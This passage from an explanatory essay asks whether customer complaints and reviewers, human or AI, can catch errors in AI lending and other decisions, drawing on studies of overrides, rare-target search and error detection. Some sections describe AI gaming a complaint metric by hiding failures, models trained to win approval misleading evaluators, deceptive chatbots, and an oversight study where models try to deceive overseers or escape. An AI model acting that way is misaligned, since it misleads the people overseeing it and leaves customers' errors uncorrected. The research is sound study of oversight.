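| 10% | 10,000 | 2,700 | 180 | 7,480 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 270 | 198 | 928 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 27 | 200 | 273 |

At the lowest error rate, the bank would have made fewer mistakes if it had thrown the complaints away.

To find the break-even point, write v for the share of complaints that are justified and a for the reviewer's accuracy. For each complaint, review corrects av errors on average and adds (1 − a)(1 − v). It reduces the total when

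av > (1 − a)(1 − v), which simplifies to v > 1 − a

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time therefore helps only if more than 10% of complaints are justified. With this bank's complaint rates, that requires the AI's error rate to be above about 0.74%. If the AI's error rate is 0.1%, only 1.5% of complaints are justified, so the reviewer would have to be right more than 98.5% of the time to help.

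The result changes if she makes one kind of mistake less often than the other. Suppose she still catches 90% of the wrong refusals but reverses only 1% of the correct ones. At an error rate of 0.1%, she corrects 27 errors and adds 20, which cuts the total from 100 to 93.

She can't get there just by being stricter. In signal detection theory, the standard account of such judgements, a reviewer who demands stronger evidence makes fewer wrong reversals but also misses more real errors. Assume that the apparent strength of justified complaints follows one bell curve and that of unfounded complaints follows another of equal width. If the original reviewer raised her standard until she wrongly reversed only 1% of correct refusals, she would catch about 59% of the wrong ones, and the bank would end up with 102 errors. At 0.1%, the total would fall to 93, but she would catch only about 30% of the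 wrong refusals that reached her, so nine of the 100 wrongly refused applicants would get their loans.

These sums treat a wrong approval as being as bad as a wrong refusal. At the lowest error rate, the 90% reviewer adds 200 wrong approvals and corrects 27 wrong refusals, so her work is still worthwhile if a wrong refusal does more than about 7.4 times as much harm as a wrong approval. That could well be true when an insurer wrongly denies treatment to a cancer patient. A lender will probably consider a wrong approval worse, because a default costs it more than a lost customer.

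The sums also assume that the complaint contains no new evidence, such as proof that the court judgment in the courier's file belongs to someone else.

### When people overrule an algorithm

Judges who overrule a risk score face a task similar to that of the bank's reviewer. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm recommends whether to release each defendant before trial, and the judges often override it. A judge who releases more people will see more missed hearings and new arrests, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They used differences between judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, much as Kleinberg and colleagues did in New York.

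Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than choosing at random.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference probably came from information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to memorable cases. After a case in which police arrested a released defendant for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants.

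Nobody had complained to these judges about the algorithm's recommendation. A reviewer who receives the courier's signed delivery contract has a better chance of resembling the successful 10% of judges than one who rereads the same file and disagrees with the model's estimate, who will probably resemble the other 90%.

In medicine, human reviewers seem to have fallen behind AI models within months. OpenAI's HealthBench scores answers to health questions against criteria that doctors helped to write. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them. By April 2025, the newer models GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring doctors, and editing no longer improved the answers. GPT-4.1 did the scoring, though its scoring matched doctors' judgments about as often as doctors agree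 with each other. Doctors who can't improve the average answer may still recognise a dangerous one, so the benchmark does not show that medical review has become useless.

Reviewers may also lose skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI erodes the abilities people need to oversee it. It builds on Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to step in. A loan officer who has not assessed an application for five years may be a poor judge of the courier's complaint. The paper is a position paper that draws on research into other tasks, and it includes no measurements of complaint reviewers.

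### Missing what is rare

Reviewers may change their standards as justified complaints become rarer, much as people do when they search for rare objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in Wolfe and colleagues' original experiment, published in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when a target was present half the time and 30% when it was present 1% of the time.

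Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists at an American hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 extra mammograms into the normal screening work, 50 of them with cancer. About 1% of all the mammograms screened showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during normal screening. Rarity was not the only difference, because the radiologists knew the later session was an experiment, but one might expect them to have been more careful when they thought the patients were real.

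The radiologists may have been as good at seeing cancer as before. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people distinguished rare targets about as well as common ones, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a rare one. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so publication bias may have exaggerated the average effect.

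At the invented bank's lowest error rate, justified complaints would be about as rare as cancers were in that clinic. If a reviewer responds as the radiologists did, she will behave like the stricter reviewer in the calculation. She will wrongly reverse fewer of the bank's decisions, but she will also reject more of the few complaints that are justified.

Her response could also depend on whether she ever finds out that she was wrong. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect in studies that told people after every attempt whether they had been correct, which complaint reviewers are seldom told. They also describe classification experiments in which people without feedback did the opposite and began to count borderline cases when real examples became rarer. A reviewer who did this would reverse more correct refusals.

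Rare kinds of error may be especially easy to miss. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often sees misreported incomes might likewise not consider that a court judgment belongs to someone else with the same name.

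Some results are more encouraging. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses that people corrected when given the chance. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets in medical images were rare, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. A reviewer who spends an hour on each file should be less prone to such misses than one who clears a hundred complaints a day.

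### Are the remaining errors harder to notice?

The clearest measurements come from AI models that check other models' work. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without seeing the right answers. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

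The weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious slips. The stronger ones tended to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. This fooled checkers who had only the solution to read, but someone who experiences the result may still notice the mistake. For example, a builder who cuts a beam to the wrong length will find out when it doesn't fit, however convincing the calculation was.

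In 2024 Wen and colleagues showed that training a model to win human evaluators' approval could lead the evaluators to accept more wrong answers without making the answers more accurate. Liang and colleagues later found in a shopping experiment that buyers revised their opinion of bad advice once they learned how it had turned out.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this over repeated conversations. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. The researchers instructed some chatbots to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

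| Did participants learn the right answer after each conversation? | Followed the always-right chatbot | Followed the always-wrong chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

In an experiment with honest and deceptive chatbots, people learned to distrust the deceptive one within a few conversations when they received feedback, but could not tell which kind they were talking to without it. This strongly supports relying on results instead of arguments, but only when the results arrive promptly. Because the experiment compared honest chatbots with deceptive ones, it cannot show whether a more capable model's honest mistakes are harder to spot.

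Smaller findings suggest why people miss errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who agreed with a model's answer were less likely to examine its reasoning, and omissions were the hardest errors to detect. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent writing and citations could hide factual mistakes from human evaluators. More capable models generally write more fluently, so their remaining errors may be harder to notice.

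Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used AI models to classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The classifiers found a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of the failed conversations the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Like the patients who notice harm and never complain, some of these users probably noticed the failure without saying so, because the most common pattern was a conversation that ended abruptly.

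The researchers then gave 2,000 of the old prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is good evidence that more capable models make fewer errors. Most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible, but this is weak evidence of whether people would have noticed them, because each test consisted of one prompt and one answer, with no user who could object.

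Whether an error gets noticed also depends on the user. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), the most skilled users visibly reacted to 59% of failures and the least skilled to 12%. Failures occurred in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users', partly because the skilled users attempted harder tasks. The least skilled users accounted for a growing share of conversations in the data. If better AI attracts more people who accept whatever it tells them, complaints could catch a smaller share of errors even if the errors are no subtler.

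The courier knows that she was refused a loan and has no van, whether the bank used a weak model or a strong one. But a chatbot that explains the refusal fluently might persuade her that the bank was right, and then she would not complain.

### Why are there so few complaints about firms' AI?

About three-quarters of UK financial firms use AI, but the Financial Ombudsman Service has received few complaints about it. This may be because the systems make few errors, because customers don't notice the errors, or because customers complain about a decision without knowing that AI was involved.

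These explanations predict different things. If errors are rare, a random audit of the firms' decisions should find few. If customers don't notice errors, the audit should find many that nobody reported. If customers don't mention AI, the complaints are already in the Service's files under headings such as refused credit or blocked accounts. The Service could check this last explanation cheaply by choosing a few hundred complaints at random and asking each firm whether AI had contributed to the decision.

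Missing labels probably explain at least some of the scarcity, since a customer refused by a bank can rarely see what software it used. The three-quarters figure may also overstate how much there is to complain about, because it counts firms that use AI only to summarise meetings. The Service does not give the number of complaints or the number of decisions that involved AI, so its report is weak evidence for any of the three explanations.

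Some complaints may never reach the Service. Citizens Advice, a British charity, has reported problems with financial "advice" that people get from AI, but the Service cannot consider complaints about unregulated AI platforms. Firms also use AI to sort incoming messages, and the Service warns that a rigid system could filter out complex or unusual cases. Complaints from customers who can describe a bad outcome but not its cause might be among the first filtered out.

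### When complaints become a target

The case for relying on outcome complaints is that people can check a result even when they can't follow the reasoning, as Goldman's novices could check an eclipse. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how such checks might gradually stop working. Machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure, because it can try many things and keep what works. But many things people care about are hard to measure, so people measure substitutes, such as reported crime instead of actual crime.

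At first, raising a score also improves what it is meant to measure. Christiano argued that as systems get better at raising the score, they increasingly find ways to do so that don't help anyone. In one of his examples, a police force might at first reduce complaints by policing better, and later by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. People would correct such problems for a while, but the corrections would eventually become too complicated for them to judge, and would depend on measurements with the same weakness.

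A bank could do this by accident if it trained its model to minimise complaints as well as defaults. The model might learn to approve borderline applicants who complain readily and refuse those who seldom do. Complaints would then fall without the decisions getting any better. Complaints are useful evidence about the courier's refusal partly because nobody trained the model to avoid them.

Some evidence already supports a mild version of Christiano's argument. In a simulation by Liang and colleagues, customers became more satisfied while the advice they received got worse. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of real conversations with the chatbot Claude in which people rated the conversations favourably even though their beliefs or actions became less in line with reality.

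But Liang and colleagues also found that judging advice after a simulated outcome produced a much better chatbot, which supports the view that results remain a useful check. Christiano accepts that such repairs are possible but predicts that they will eventually fail. An hour-long experiment can't show whether he is right, because his prediction is about what would happen over decades.

The argument is weakest for results that people can't easily misperceive, such as a refused loan or a car that brakes on an empty road. It is stronger for pensions, schooling and policing, where people rely on the institution's own reports to know how well things are going.

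### Can AI help reviewers keep up?

The bank could give its reviewer an AI assistant. But if the assistant is weaker than the system it checks, it may have the same trouble as a human reviewer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models play four games in which one tried to deceive or escape and the other tried to stop it. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about 10 of 11 games.

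| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding a hidden killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding malicious code | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated escape | 9.4% |

These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, each checking a slightly stronger model. The rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger. The estimates are probably too pessimistic for the bank, whose model makes mistakes but isn't trying to fool anyone.

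Debate had the best result and is also the most like an appeal, because a judge hears both sides. More capable models were better judges but not much more persuasive as debaters. A reviewer might therefore do better with two assistants, one arguing for the courier and the other for the bank, than with a single assistant that gives a verdict.

A better checker does not always help much. When Zhou and colleagues had models check solutions by strong problem-solvers, GPT-4o improved results only slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model.

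A complaint can point out an error that the checker would otherwise miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked two models to improve faulty answers, with and without feedback about the fault. On 2,000 answers with deliberately inserted errors, feedback raised the share fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the stronger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the weaker one.

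The stronger model gained fewer percentage points because it had fewer failures left to fix. Feedback cut those failures by about two-thirds, compared with 61% for the weaker model, so justified complaints were at least as useful per remaining error to the more capable system. The test used simulated feedback that always concerned a real fault. It therefore shows what a system can do with a justified complaint, but doesn't show how to pick one out from 67 others.

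With feedback from real conversations, the stronger model's success rate rose from 70% to 89%. That figure is less reliable, because an answer counted as fixed if it addressed the feedback, which favours a model that has read the feedback. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with the automated scoring.

The same study gives a reason not to let AI screen complaints alone. In some of the real conversations, the stronger model fixed the problem when it revised the answer with the user's feedback, but not without it. An AI judge that compared these two revisions without seeing the feedback preferred the corrected one in just 34% of cases. Models tended to be worse at judging problems they could not fix by themselves. A bank that used a similar model to screen complaints could reject the ones containing information the model lacked.

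An assistant can avoid this weakness by checking facts instead of giving a second opinion on the whole decision. Comparing the date of birth on the court judgment with the courier's would show that the judgment was against someone else with the same name. The assistant would not have to be more capable than the bank's model to do this.
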